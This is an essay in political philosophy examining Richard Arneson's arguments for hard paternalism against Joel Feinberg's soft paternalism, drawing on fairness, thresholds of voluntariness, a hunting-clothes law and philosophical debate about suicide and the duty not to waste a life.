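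The argument from fairness could do without the later view and rely only on mistakes that people would recognise themselves if they reflected carefully enough. It would still support hard paternalism, because Feinberg's standard protects many choices that people would reject after such reflection. This version also fits the second premise better. A person with poor foresight can plausibly say that she was unlucky, but it is odd to tell someone who is content with her unusual values that she has had bad luck.

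### Are the bad choosers responsible?

An obvious objection is that people who choose badly are responsible for the results. If two sisters inherit the same amount, and one saves it while the other gambles it away, few people think the first owes the second anything. On this view, inequality that comes from people's own choices is fair, so the state doesn't make society fairer by preventing it.

Resisting this was awkward for Arneson, because he had helped develop luck egalitarianism, the theory that inequalities are unfair when they come from luck and fair when they come from choices for which people are responsible. Voigt quotes a 1990 article in which Arneson says that justice does not require society to correct inequalities due to a person's "voluntary choice or fault", as long as it is proper to hold her responsible. Hard paternalism therefore seems to prevent inequalities that are fair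 under Arneson's own theory.

In the 1989 article, Arneson replies that people are mostly not responsible for how prudent they are. He allows that inequalities due to a person's own fault are not unfair. But on any account of fault, he argues, "accidents of genetic endowment" and early childhood explain much of the difference between good and bad choosers. Some imprudence may still be a person's own fault, but not enough to make most of the resulting inequality fair. He cautiously concludes that paternalism "remains in the running" as one appropriate response.

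Suppose two hikers reach the woods in hunting season, both sober, calm and aware that a hunter shot someone last year. The first grew up with parents who taught her to picture what might go wrong. The second has a reckless temperament and comes from a family that never planned more than a week ahead. She puts on a red jacket, but he leaves his in the car because he thinks it looks ridiculous, and a hunter shoots him.

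On Feinberg's standard, both choices may well be voluntary enough. Nobody threatened or misled the second hiker, and he was in a fit state to decide. But he didn't choose his temperament or his parents, and they largely explain why he is in hospital and the first hiker is not. The decision can have been his own even though he was unlucky to be someone who would make it.

A choice can be voluntary enough to rule out interference but not voluntary enough to make the resulting inequality fair. Feinberg's test limits when other people may overrule a decision, so he had reason to keep it fairly easy to pass. A test of fairness determines whether someone who ends up with less has a complaint about it, and there is no similar reason to keep that test easy to pass. Voigt makes the same distinction and adds that on the more demanding versions of luck egalitarianism, few if any real choices would make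 the resulting inequality fair.

The distinction answers the charge that Arneson contradicted himself, but the claim about genes and childhood is still empirical. In the 1989 passage he treats it as something anybody would concede. That seems reasonable for large differences in foresight or self-control, but it is less obvious for differences in effort, where people are readier to blame each other. The argument may also excuse too much. If bad choosers are not to blame for their imprudence, good choosers can hardly take credit for their prudence, and it becomes unclear what anyone is responsible for.

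Arneson has since accepted much of this. He suggests that what people deserve depends roughly on how hard they try in good faith to direct their will towards what is right and good, adjusted for how easy they naturally find this. He allows that the adjustment may ultimately leave no differences in what people deserve. In 1989 he didn't need to go nearly so far, since he claimed only that most of the inequality between good and bad choosers was not their fault.

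### Reckless Bert

The economist Marc Fleurbaey later persuaded Arneson that responsibility should matter less than luck egalitarians thought. At a conference in Caen in 1996, Fleurbaey described Bert, a young man who has had a fair start in life. Bert rides his motorcycle recklessly where he can hurt only himself, and has chosen not to buy insurance. He crashes and will spend the rest of his life in a vegetative state unless he has an operation that would restore him at small cost to others. If people have no claim to help once they have wasted fair opportunities, nobody owes Bert the operation. Fleurbaey thought justice plainly required the operation, and Arneson came to agree.

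Arneson then worked out which features of the case matter. The operation does much good cheaply. Bert is young and will have a terrible life without it, whereas a grandfather who had already lived well would have a weaker claim. Bert's bad luck is also out of proportion to what he did wrong, though this would be less true if he had crashed repeatedly. And his imprudence did nobody else any good, whereas someone who rushed into a burning building to rescue people would have an extra claim to aid. Arneson concluded that the value of a benefit depends on its size, how badly off the recipient would be without it, and how deserving the recipient is.

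This changes the argument about paternalism. In the 1989 version, if a bad chooser is fully responsible for a loss, the resulting inequality is fair, so fairness gives no reason to prevent it. On the later view, her responsibility only makes preventing the loss less valuable. Even a small reduction can still decide whether a ban is justified. In the original example with square roots, if the bad choosers' fault reduced the weight of their gains by just a tenth, the good choosers' losses would outweigh those gains and the ban would not be justified.

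Bert's case does not show that anyone may coerce him. He would presumably be glad of the operation, whereas a law against reckless riding would have stopped him against his will. The fact that people are owed help does not settle how others should help them, and the state can help bad choosers in other ways, such as by teaching them, insuring them or giving them money. If taxes could transfer wellbeing without loss, the good choosers in the example could raise each bad chooser's wellbeing by 3 while losing only 0.75 each, which is less than they lose under the ban.

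Real taxes cannot do this. A bad chooser is likely to spend the money badly too, and no payment can compensate a hiker who has been killed by a hunter. The case for restricting people rather than compensating them is therefore strongest where the harm is permanent and the restriction is slight, as with the red jacket. It is weaker for a gambler whose losses the state could partly reimburse.

Feinberg could accept all of this, including that the second hiker was unlucky in his temperament and that his injury leaves him unfairly worse off, and still oppose the restriction because the decision about the jacket was the hiker's to make. Arneson concedes that his argument concerns only the part of morality that deals with wellbeing, and that many people also recognise a right of autonomy. He says that the distribution of gains and losses puts this right "in an unflattering light". That is fair,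 but a right can benefit people unequally and still be worth having. Freedom of speech benefits articulate people more than inarticulate people, and hardly anyone thinks this is a reason for censorship. Arneson therefore needs separate arguments against personal sovereignty, and he offered several in 2005.

Later writers applied the argument from fairness to risky medical research, and critics objected that classing some adults as bad choosers is disrespectful.

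### The other "principle of fairness"

Arneson's chapter *Paternalism and the principle of fairness* (2013) is about a different kind of fairness from the 1989 article. It defends the principle, associated with Hart and John Rawls, that when people restrain themselves to make a fair cooperative scheme work, those who benefit from the scheme owe them the same restraint. The unfairness here is free riding, which means enjoying what others provide without doing one's share.

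Arneson (2011), in *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness*, the handout for a talk on the same subject, describes a village threatened by bandits. Some farmers organise a rota of sentries, which makes everyone in the valley safer. A farmer who refuses to take his turn is still protected, because the sentries cannot keep the bandits away from his neighbours without keeping them away from him. Arneson thinks the others may make him do his share. He limits the principle of fairness to schemes that are worth joining and whose benefits the providers cannot withhold from people who refuse to contribute.

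The philosopher Christopher Wellman objected that this is paternalistic, since it justifies coercing someone by pointing to benefits he never asked for. Arneson replies that the others force the farmer to stand guard for their own sake, so that he doesn't exploit them. They need not think he has misjudged his own interests, because shirking may well be best for him. Locking him in his house at night to stop him wandering into the bandits' path would be paternalism.

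The 2013 chapter therefore does not support the 1989 argument. A hiker who refuses to wear red need not be taking advantage of anyone, so the unfairness of free riding gives no reason to stop him. The theoretical setting also differs, since the chapter aims to help develop a moral theory that does not judge everything by consequences. In the handout, Arneson adds that forcing the farmer to stand guard need not be wrong even if it were paternalistic. He would defend the view that nothing is wrong with hard paternalism as such.

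## Arneson's 2005 case against voluntariness as the dividing line

Most of Arneson's 2005 article attacks personal sovereignty directly, with arguments that do not depend on fairness. They vary a good deal in strength.

### Soft paternalism between two opponents

A soft paternalist like Feinberg has to answer both hard antipaternalists, who think he interferes too much, and hard paternalists, who think he interferes too little. Arneson thinks that whatever Feinberg would naturally say to one group causes him trouble with the other.

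Feinberg's position is open to the natural complaints against both hard antipaternalism and hard paternalism. He would let people ruin themselves for nothing, as long as they do so voluntarily enough. He would also overrule some people who claim a right to run their own lives, even badly, since a man whose choice is not quite voluntary enough may say "It's my life" with as much conviction as anybody else. Arneson says the soft paternalist defends only "personal sovereignty lite".

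Feinberg can give both opponents the same answer, that people should suffer only the harms they have really chosen. He would therefore stop the man with the arsenic but not the informed smoker. The position is consistent, but it makes everything depend on voluntariness. A choice slightly too impulsive to count as voluntary may be nearly as much the person's own as one that just passes, and it is hard to see why the state may override the first for her own good but must respect the second whatever happens to her.

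Kalle Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, doubts that Feinberg's position is especially unstable. He points out that even hard antipaternalists have to accept part of Feinberg's list, because nobody thinks we must stand by while an infant, or someone acting at gunpoint, harms herself. They differ from Feinberg only in how much voluntariness they require. This is a good reply to the charge that the middle position is uniquely awkward, but it doesn't show that voluntariness can serve as the dividing line Feinberg needs. Grill, who rejects antipaternalism altogether, agrees with Arneson that it can't.

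Some antipaternalists go much further than Feinberg. *The Duty Against Paternalism* argues that liberals should protect freedom rather than autonomy. Only rational creatures can be autonomous, but children, mentally incompetent people and even animals can be free, so even a defective choice can deserve protection. On this view, one may intervene in someone's life only with her consent. The view avoids Feinberg's dependence on voluntariness, but few readers will want to extend it to infants.

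### A vague line and an arbitrary line

Two complaints about Feinberg's threshold are easily confused. The first is that it is vague. No particular sip of beer makes the hiker too drunk to decide about her jacket, so the ranger will meet people he cannot classify. The second is that it is arbitrary. Even if the ranger could measure voluntariness exactly, and a choice scoring 70 passed while one scoring 69 failed, a one-point difference could hardly matter as much as Feinberg needs it to.

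The objection that voluntariness is vague is the weaker one. The distinction between children and adults is vague too, and officials handle such distinctions with presumptions and hearings, as Feinberg proposed. A hard paternalist cannot fairly raise this objection, because a law against grossly imprudent risks also needs a vague boundary.

The charge of arbitrariness, which is the one Arneson makes, is more serious. Grill develops it by comparing cases on either side of the line. Suppose the ranger's reason to respect the hiker's liberty has a strength of 10 and his reason to save her from being shot has a strength of 50. If her choice falls just short of voluntary enough, both reasons count, and the case for stopping her is stronger by 40. If her choice just passes, her own good no longer counts, and the case for letting her go is stronger by 10. If she had known one more fact about the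 hunters or slept one more hour, an overwhelmingly justified interference could have become a clearly unjustified one.

Most thresholds are not like this. Grill gives the contrasting example of a walker who has to decide whether a bridge is safe enough to cross or she should take a long detour. She has to draw a line somewhere, but near the line the two options are about equally good, so it matters little if she puts the line slightly in the wrong place. Calling Feinberg's line vague does not help him either, because there would then be a band of cases with no right answer between overwhelmingly justified interference and clearly unjustified interference.

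Grill also asks why the threshold should change how liberty counts. A fourteen-year-old's liberty matters, and adults weigh it against her welfare when they consider restricting it for her own good. If weighing respects her liberty adequately, it is unclear why an adult's liberty should rule out weighing the adult's welfare at all.

Arneson suggests that antipaternalists who want to avoid the jump could give a person's own good less weight the more voluntary her choice is. Suppose its weight falls in proportion as voluntariness rises. At 80 per cent voluntariness, the danger of strength 50 counts as 10 and exactly balances the hiker's liberty. A danger of strength 20 reaches the balance at 50 per cent, and one of strength 200 at 95 per cent. This keeps Feinberg's sliding scale without the sudden jump.

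With this repair, however, a competent adult's own good is a reason to coerce her unless her choice is perfectly voluntary, and Feinberg himself thought that hardly any choices are. An antipaternalist who accepts the repair therefore agrees with the hard paternalist that her own good is a reason to coerce her even when her choice is voluntary enough, and disagrees only about how much that reason counts.

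A defender of Feinberg could answer that the law already relies on thresholds like his. A patient who is barely competent may refuse a blood transfusion and die, while doctors may treat one who falls just short of competence. Officials need such rules because people would not trust them to weigh each patient's liberty against her life. This is a good practical defence, but it is awkward for Feinberg, who criticised Mill for opposing paternalism only as a matter of strategy.

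### What the analogy with nations supports

Feinberg modelled personal sovereignty on national sovereignty, and Arneson argues that the model suits hard antipaternalism better. A nation may mismanage its affairs as long as it respects its treaties and the rights of other nations. If the Mexican government based its economic policy on demonstrably false theories, the United States would still violate Mexico's right of self-determination by sending troops to stop it. National sovereignty protects even ill-informed decisions, so if personal sovereignty resembles it, a badly informed hiker should be free to go into the woods.

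The example does not settle the matter, because there are other reasons not to invade Mexico. Invasions kill people, and invaders who claim to know best usually have other motives. In a milder case, a finance ministry types the wrong account number and is about to send its reserves to a stranger. A foreign bank that holds the payment while it calls the ministry hardly violates the country's sovereignty. Feinberg can say the same about knocking the fork out of the hand of the man with the arsenic. Nations can also act under duress, and few people would say that a treaty signed at gunpoint expresses a nation's will.

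These replies defend only part of Feinberg's view. The ministry will be glad to correct the account number, but a government with a false economic theory may keep it after hearing every objection. Mr. Roe, who insists against his doctor's advice that a harmful drug is harmless, is more like the government, and Feinberg lets the state overrule him. On the national model, Roe should be free to take the drug. Feinberg could give up the model, but he would then need another way to explain why sovereignty is all or nothing.

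### Voluntary choice as a means to a good life

Arneson also doubts that voluntary choice is valuable enough to serve as Feinberg's dividing line. A lucky person can have a wonderful life without ever making a choice that scores high on Feinberg's scale, while an unlucky person can make a long series of calm, informed and uncoerced choices that all end in disaster. Arneson thinks an aim is good because it would withstand ideal scrutiny, whether or not anybody has scrutinised it. He concludes that voluntary choice is a tool that works in some circumstances, and that people should put it aside when it doesn't.

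One of Grill's cases, adapted from Mill's, illustrates the unlucky chooser. A calm and intelligent woman knows the general condition of a bridge but miscalculates whether it will hold her. Nobody is pressuring her, and she is acting in character. Her choice is highly voluntary, and it will probably kill her. Feinberg's sliding scale allows a bystander to stop her, because with so much at stake even a small defect can make a choice insufficiently voluntary. But once a choice is voluntary enough for the risk, Feinberg has to treat the disaster as irrelevant.

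Grill adds that the scale can be sensitive to the wrong thing. It requires less voluntariness from people playing Russian roulette than from someone planning a suicide for considered reasons, simply because roulette is less likely to kill. He thinks the kind of liberty at stake and its value should count instead.

Feinberg could avoid these cases only by making his standard so strict that it protected hardly anyone, and Arneson notes that Feinberg was well aware of this.

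The comparison with a tool is less useful as an objection to Feinberg, because it assumes Mill's view of why people should decide for themselves, which Feinberg rejected. He would not have been surprised that his theory protects a series of disastrous voluntary choices. The argument is more useful as a challenge to explain why voluntary choice is so valuable, if not for its results.

Arneson's own explanation is that autonomy is a key part of a good life. He agrees that a life spent under other people's orders would not be good for anyone. But other parts of a good life can matter more on a particular occasion, and he thinks that "a hard coercive shove away from the bad" can sometimes leave a person better off despite the autonomy she loses.

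### Slight infringements and enormous harms

Arneson's best argument concerns the absoluteness of the right. He says every right protects an interest, and breaches of the same right can damage that interest to very different degrees. Property rights cover even a spare shirt button. The right not to be killed covers even a man who has fallen from a tall building and will hit the ground in two seconds. If somebody in an office shoots him for target practice, the shot infringes his right but does almost no damage to the interest it protects.

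Paternalism also varies in how much control it takes from people. A theocracy that dictates nearly every important decision leaves them with little control over their lives, while a seat belt law leaves them with almost as much as before. Any infringement of a person's right must be weighed against her own good, since protecting anyone else would not be paternalistic, and her life may be at stake. Arneson calls it "fanaticism" to insist on the right even when the infringement is slight and the harm it would prevent is enormous.

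He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. To infringe a right is to do what it forbids, which may or may not be wrong all things considered, and to violate a right is to infringe it wrongly. A legislator can therefore admit that the red jacket rule infringes the hiker's right but deny that it wrongs her.

Heidi Malm (2005), in *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy*, discusses Feinberg's view that sovereignty is all or nothing, which makes weighing the wrong procedure. A judge who finds that a field belongs to a farmer does not then ask whether the neighbour would get more use out of it. Legislators may perhaps weigh considerations when deciding how far a person's domain extends, or how voluntary a choice must be, but once they find that a voluntary choice lies within the domain, they have to stop weighing.

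This explains what an absolute right would be like but gives no reason to believe that one exists. Even the farmer's neighbour may run across the field to escape a fire. Feinberg's suggestion that some minor choices fall outside a person's domain would answer the shirt button example. But it fits poorly with a line Malm quotes, where Feinberg gives people absolute control of whatever is in their domain "however trivial it may be".

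Interference with an important choice can also be slight. Suppose that walking this trail in brown clothes is the great project of the hiker's life, and that she is sober and fully informed. The ranger sees hunters crossing the path and wants to hold her at the gate for one minute, but she refuses to wait. If her right is absolute, he may not delay her for even a minute to save her life, which is very hard to believe.

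An antipaternalist can instead adopt a weaker right, which usually prevails but gives way when enough is at stake. *Paternalism and Exclusion* defends an approach of this kind. It accepts that there is always something wrong with paternalism, but does not explain this by excluding paternalistic reasons from consideration. The weaker right preserves much of what attracts people to personal sovereignty, but it concedes hard paternalism, which holds only that a person's good sometimes outweighs her choice.

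Feinberg's claim about criminal law is in one respect stronger than the claim that people have an absolute right against interference. As Arneson points out, someone can have such a right even when there are good reasons to interfere, but Feinberg says that harm to a consenting person is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition.

Grill shows the difference with a woman about to perform a dangerous stunt that also puts a passer-by at some risk. Suppose her liberty counts for 10, the passer-by's safety for 8 and her own safety for 3. The two reasons for stopping her add up to 11, which is more than 10. But Feinberg has to leave out the 3, and 8 is less than 10, so the stunt goes ahead. The performer may even agree that her safety counts for 3 and object only that 8 is too high for the passer-by's safety.

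Feinberg's defender can reply that the performer has accepted her own risk, so it cannot be used to strengthen a case for protecting someone else that is too weak on its own. This reply is coherent, but it leaves the passer-by, who accepted no risk, in danger because of a rule about the performer's sovereignty.

### Feinberg's account of a person's good

Feinberg thought what is ultimately good for someone depends on what she wants for its own sake. If a man wants above all to count the blades of grass on courthouse lawns, then counting them is his good. Feinberg added a list of "welfare interests", such as life, health, money and physical security, which people need for almost any plan they might have. There are exceptions, since poor health would be in someone's interest if it kept a dictator from sending him to the salt mines.

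Arneson suspects that this account makes it easier to rank the right above the good. If a person's good is only the satisfaction of her desires, losing some of it may not seem to matter much morally. But if some lives are better than others regardless of what people want, respecting a choice may condemn someone to a grim life when she could have had a good one.

This suspicion fits the man on the courthouse lawn better than it fits the hiker. Being shot at twenty-two is a disaster for her on any theory, including one that measures her loss by the desires she will never satisfy. A desire theory helps Feinberg in a different way. It makes a person's choices conflict with her good less often, so a right that always prevails harms her less.

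They still conflict when people are mistaken, hasty or weak-willed, so hard paternalists don't need an objective account of the good, and Arneson did without one in 1989. Grill accepts people's own view of their good for the sake of argument throughout his article and still rejects antipaternalism.

Arneson claims only that the desire theory is a prop that makes Feinberg's view somewhat more plausible, and he leaves the debate about human good for another occasion. He also notes that Feinberg's standard already tests some desires against the facts. A man might want for its own sake to live in the woods as his grandfather did, but lose all interest when he learns that his grandfather lived in town. If a factual mistake can make a choice nonvoluntary, Feinberg could let the state hold this man back until someone told him the truth.

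### The hunting-clothes law

Arneson expects arguments from examples to be inconclusive because real laws are blunt, officials may be corrupt or incompetent, and people respond to laws in ways legislators do not foresee. The best examples for a paternalist are laws against things almost everybody recognises as bad. He imagines a society that is relaxed about most recreational drugs but bans methamphetamine because the long-term misery it causes far exceeds the pleasure. Most people would not find this society objectionably illiberal, though it would not count as liberal on Feinberg's definition.

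When a law seems both sensible and paternalistic, Feinberg argues either that it isn't sensible or that it has some other justification. He looks for another justification for the rule that hikers must wear red in hunting season. Arneson lists the reasons Feinberg could give and then changes the facts so that none of them applies.

| Reason for the law, apart from the safety of informed hikers | Arneson's stipulation |
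|---|---|
| Some hikers would dress in dull colours without thinking about the danger. | Everybody knows the facts. The young people who go without red enjoy taking flamboyant risks. |
| The public would have to pay for treating the injured. | Anyone without suitable clothing must buy insurance that covers the costs, and the state can enforce this efficiently. |
| Hunters who shoot someone by accident would suffer remorse. | The hunters take due care, have no sympathy for these "young fools" and feel no guilt if an accident happens. |

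The only people still harmed are those who knowingly chose the risk. Arneson still finds the law "obviously good and sensible policy" and thinks the harm to the imprudent hikers is enough to justify it. He answers those who would rather change the culture of risk-taking by saying that a ban may be as good a way as any to do that. Even if nothing can change the culture, banning this one form of risk-taking may still make people's lives go much better.

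Readers used to remorseful hunters and public hospitals may keep reacting to them even after being told to imagine them away. Arneson answers that the danger to the hikers was always the most prominent feature of the case, so the law unsurprisingly still seems right without the other features. That is plausible, but he has little more to offer a reader who reacts differently.

Feinberg could also say that the colour of a jacket is too minor for personal sovereignty to cover. This would save his view of sovereignty but not his view of criminal law. He accepts only three reasons for a prohibition: wrongful harm to others, wrongful offence to others, and harm to oneself that is not voluntary enough. Arneson's example excludes all three. So even if the hiker has no sovereign right to wear brown, a legislator who follows Feinberg has no reason to make her wear red.

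The stipulation about flamboyant risk-taking ensures that the hikers choose voluntarily, but it also makes Arneson's case harder to defend because the choice now matters more to them. They look less like Dworkin's driver and more like his mountaineers. Arneson needs to say that the thrill of dodging bullets is worth much less than the thrill of climbing. He may well be right, but Feinberg did not want officials to make this kind of judgement about other people's goals.

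Arneson complains that he does not know what rules soft paternalists follow when they discuss examples. If they are defending an absolute right, it must hold even in far-fetched cases. If they are discussing practical policy, simple examples prove little on either side, and people need to look at the facts of a particular society. Feinberg said that he was doing applied moral philosophy for legislators, which suggests that he was discussing policy. But Grill quotes him as saying that he was on "a quest not for useful policies but for valid principles", which would entitle Arneson to use his example.

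### Pope's charge that Feinberg stretches soft paternalism

The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope makes a similar charge in *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?* (2005). On Pope's reading of *Harm to Self*, Feinberg considers hard paternalism superfluous because soft paternalism can justify every reasonable restriction on conduct that affects only the person herself. Pope thinks this seems to work only because Feinberg "stretches" soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism.

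The case of the thoughtless hikers is a good test of this charge. If half the people in the woods have never considered the hunters, a rule that binds everyone is a natural way to protect that half. If only one in a thousand has never considered them, the rule looks more like hard paternalism presented as soft paternalism.

We can tell the difference by asking whether a legislator would accept an exemption. Suppose that hikers could sign a form and wear whatever they liked once they had satisfied the ranger that they were sober and knew the danger. If this were cheap and reliable, it would protect thoughtless hikers as well as a rule without exemptions, and a soft paternalist should prefer it. A legislator who rejected it, and was not worried about hospital bills or the hunters' feelings, would presumably want to protect informed hikers from themselves. In practice, exemptions cost money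 and people sign forms without reading them, so a rule without exemptions need not be a sign of stretching.

Arneson praises Feinberg for not escaping a hard case about suicide by claiming that nobody could choose such a thing voluntarily. On Arneson's reading, Feinberg avoids the crudest way of stretching soft paternalism, so critics who think he stretches it have to show this one restriction at a time.

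Pope concludes that if the real reason for a public health restriction is hard paternalism, its supporters should admit this so that others can criticise that reason. Feinberg's followers should agree. If a ban's supporters tell a smoker that it protects people who don't know the facts, she has no chance to dispute their unstated view that her pleasure isn't worth the risk.

### From principle to policy

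Arneson begins his article by claiming that Feinberg made the best available case against hard paternalism, and that its failure therefore shows, about as definitively as moral argument can, that no such case will succeed. This conclusion is too strong, since somebody may yet think of a better argument.

Arneson aims only to remove the objections of principle to paternalism, not to show that it is generally a good policy. He wants the article to persuade even people who reject consequentialism and believe in a right to self-determination. He calls his defence provisional because he finds Feinberg's question poorly defined.

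Whether a particular law is a good idea depends on facts that Arneson's hunting example leaves out, such as how well officials will administer it and what people will do instead. Arneson suspects the case for paternalism will win at this level too, but he says a serious argument for this would have to be of a different kind. He also thinks a reasonable policy would target only imprudence that does nobody else any good, and would leave alone people who reasonably sacrifice their own interests to help others. If the right Feinberg defends does not settle the matter, he says, philosophers should return to Mill's broadly utilitarian liberalism and reconsider whether Mill's arguments for a complete ban on paternalism were adequate.

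Russ Shafer-Landau (2005), in *Liberalism and Paternalism*, illustrates how a sympathetic reader could come to doubt Feinberg's case. He calls it the most thorough critique of legal paternalism that any liberal philosopher has produced. It once convinced him, but he is now less sure, and this makes him uneasy, partly because he would like to be able to justify his strong liberal instincts. Readers with such doubts can still oppose the red jacket rule. But they can no longer be confident that the hiker's knowing what she was doing is enough to settle the matter, so they will also need to argue about how much the rule would protect her and how much it would burden her.

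## Suicide and the duty not to waste a life: the 2005 exchange with Edmundson

Near the end of his 2005 article, Arneson considers Tom, a young man who wants to die, unlike the hiker who leaves her red jacket in the car but hopes to come home alive. Tom has had a disappointment; perhaps another candidate got the job he wanted, his partner left him, or somebody else adopted the rabbit he had hoped to take home from an animal shelter. He feels that the world has cheated him, and he wants to express this by ending his life. He is competent, he isn't mentally ill, and nobody has deceived him. He knows that if he lives he will forget the disappointment and carry on, but at the moment he has no interest in that.

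Arneson calls this hypothetical case the Pouting Young Adult, a label that fits few real people. Someone who wants to die after a setback is often ill or wrongly believes that things will never improve, and soft and hard paternalists agree that others may then intervene. Arneson excludes both conditions from the case, so the only remaining objection is that Tom's reason is slight compared with the life he would lose.

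### Why Feinberg has to protect Tom's choice

Personal sovereignty protects Tom unless he wrongfully harms someone else, and Arneson adds that merely failing to benefit others does not wrongfully harm them. So if Tom's death would affect others only by depriving them of good he might have done, he has a right to end his life, provided his choice is voluntary enough.

Tom's reason is so poor that one may doubt whether his choice is voluntary. But Feinberg would treat him like the Mr. Roe who wants to harm himself, whom the state must leave alone if nobody can find any impairment. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg also refuses to limit the choice of death to people who are in pain or near the end of their lives.

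Feinberg could try to justify intervening by appealing to the effect of Tom's death on others. When he discusses helmet laws, he says the best non-paternalistic argument for them is the distress that a fatal motorcycle accident causes parents, dependants and other drivers, though he is not sure this argument is good enough. A suicide can devastate a family at least as badly. But this would be a reason to protect the family, and Arneson's argument concerns cases where only the person who dies is harmed.

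Feinberg therefore has to say that the criminal law may not interfere, for instance by punishing someone who agreed to help Tom. Arneson thinks the same reasoning implies that Tom's friends may not restrain him. He feels that "something has gone radically wrong" here, but he credits Feinberg with openly accepting this implication. Feinberg discussed a similar case and called it the "litmus test for distinguishing the paternalist from the liberal".

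### The Kantian argument and the dying patient

Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, would condemn Tom's suicide, but his argument condemns a great deal more. Kant held that people must treat humanity, in themselves as well as in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. By humanity he meant the capacity for rational agency, which is the ability to set goals, make plans and act on reasons. Arneson reconstructs Kant's argument against suicide to escape pain in three steps:

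1. It is always wrong to exchange rational agency for mere benefits.
2. Someone who ends her life to escape pain makes exactly this exchange.
3. So it is always wrong to end one's life to escape pain.

Arneson tests Kant's argument on a patient whose disease will kill her slowly. Drugs cannot relieve her pain, and she can no longer do anything significant for herself or for others, but she can still think well enough to do a few crossword puzzles a day. If the argument is sound, she must endure months of agony to remain a rational agent, and Arneson does not find this credible.

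He thinks the mistake is in the first step, which treats the value of rational agency as beyond comparison. Rational agency is a bundle of abilities that people have to different degrees. It is very valuable, but mostly because it normally lets people make something of their lives. Once illness has taken away almost all of the patient's potential to do that, what remains may no longer be worth months of suffering. Arneson agrees with Feinberg that Kant exaggerated the value of an abstract capacity.

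The three views sort the two cases differently:

| View | Tom | The dying patient | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant's argument | Wrong | Wrong | Nobody may trade rational agency for benefits or relief. |
| Feinberg | Within his rights | Within her rights | The choice is voluntary enough. |
| Arneson | Wrong | Permissible | Tom still has the opportunity for a worthwhile life, and the patient has almost none. |

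Feinberg's answers differ in kind from the other two. He can agree that Tom would be acting badly, since people often have a right to do things they should not do. But he claims that nobody may use force to stop Tom.

### What Arneson takes from Velleman

Arneson found the idea for his own view in a defence of the Kantian position. In *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999), the American philosopher David Velleman recalls listening to another philosopher defend his right to smoke and die early. The smoker spoke as if enough pleasure could make up for an early death. Velleman, who was then starting a year of chemotherapy, felt insulted, both on behalf of the man's family and as a fellow person.

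He explains the insult by distinguishing what is good for a person from the value of the person herself. Her comfort and success matter only because she matters, so weighing her value against them is a mistake, like weighing an end against the means to it. He complains that debates about assisted suicide lack any sense of "a value in us that makes a claim on us".

Arneson accepts that people have a duty not to waste their lives. He rejects Velleman's explanation that rational agents have a dignity we cannot weigh against their wellbeing. Someone who rejects that explanation can hold that the duty is strong in Tom's case and weak or absent in the patient's.

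Arneson writes that Velleman's view forbids both suicides, but Velleman is less strict than that. He thinks that unbearable pain can destroy a person's ability to pursue anything except relief. Such a person has already lost the dignity that Velleman's argument was meant to protect, and death may be justified. A patient who can still enjoy a crossword might not be in that condition, so Velleman and Arneson probably disagree about her. They would agree about some patients in a worse state.

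Velleman is also more cautious about using force. He believes that ending one's life because it is no longer rewarding is wrong, but he is not sure that he would forcibly stop someone for that reason alone. He points out that another person's wrongdoing does not automatically give him permission to interfere. Arneson therefore needs to show both that Tom has a duty to live and that other people may enforce it.

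### The duty to make something of a life

Arneson calls his proposal a watered-down, secular equivalent of the doctrine that life is sacred. Except in rare and terrible circumstances, being alive is a precious opportunity to do something worthwhile, for oneself and for others. People have a moral duty to use this opportunity well and not to waste it. Arneson admits these remarks are clichés but thinks they are true and important.

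The duty is owed partly to others and partly to oneself. A person satisfies the part owed to others by benefiting anyone at all. A nurse who looks after her patients has done enough, and the children she might have taught to play the piano have no complaint. The part owed to oneself depends on how much good a person does for others. If she does little, she must at least make her life good for herself.

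A wide range of lives clearly satisfy Arneson's duty, which does not require people to make the most of their lives. Some people fall short of it but come close enough that coercing them would be wrong. Coercion might be justified only when someone is wasting their life egregiously. There are grey areas between these levels. Arneson applies the duty to suicidally reckless risks as well as to suicide, so it could also apply to the flamboyant young hikers if there are enough hunters.

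Arneson imagines Robinson Crusoe alone on his island, unable to benefit anyone else, to isolate the part of the duty owed to oneself. He thinks Crusoe would still have a duty not to throw his life away if he wanted to die for a reason as frivolous as Tom's.

A person who is owed a debt can release the debtor. If Crusoe owes it to himself to live well, it seems that he can release himself, and Arneson does not say why he can't. Elsewhere in the article he says that each person owes this duty to the moral community, as a steward of her own life. The community can refuse to release her, but anyone who stopped Tom on its behalf would be enforcing a debt to other people, which is not paternalism.

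Kant compared a person to a trustee of property that belongs to God, and to a sentry who may not leave his post. Arneson quotes Feinberg's objection that these are not persuasive models of dignity, but defends both in secular form. A sentry may not leave on a whim, but she may leave if staying would achieve nothing or would require a greater sacrifice than morality can demand. Similarly, the duty to go on living weakens as incurable suffering or extreme old age reduces what a person can still make of her life, and eventually it disappears.

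The difficulty is that somebody has to judge how much opportunity is left. Feinberg tests his own view against the play *Whose Life Is It Anyway?*, in which a sculptor paralysed from the neck down by a car accident refuses further treatment. He is neither dying nor in severe pain, and he could live for another forty years. A psychiatrist testifies that he is competent but is making the wrong decision. The judge lets him refuse, and Feinberg approves because he thinks the man's reasons, whatever they are, are good enough as long as they are his own.

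The sculptor grants that many people with equally severe disabilities live creative and dignified lives. So on Arneson's view he may still have the duty, and whether others may overrule him depends partly on what they think his life could become. Arneson could say that the sculptor falls in a range where coercion would be wrong. But the duty is much easier to apply to Tom or the dying patient than to anyone between them, and officials would most often have to apply it to the people in between.

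### Whether the argument is still welfarist

A welfarist can explain what is wrong with Tom's choice without mentioning a duty, by pointing out that Tom would lose many good years and gain nothing. Arneson's duty rests on similar reasoning, since people fulfil it by producing good for themselves or others, and it lapses when no more good is possible. Unlike Kant's argument, it never requires a person to suffer for the sake of a capacity that no longer benefits anyone.

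But the duty differs from a concern for wellbeing. Once someone has done enough to satisfy the duty, a welfarist still has a reason to improve her life. The two also treat motives differently. Suppose a second young man, whose future would be as good as Tom's, decides to die after months of serious thought because he has slightly misjudged how his life will go. Concern for wellbeing gives the same reason to save each of them. But Arneson's criticism, that it would be "deeply immoral" to treat the opportunity of having a life as trivial, applies only to Tom.

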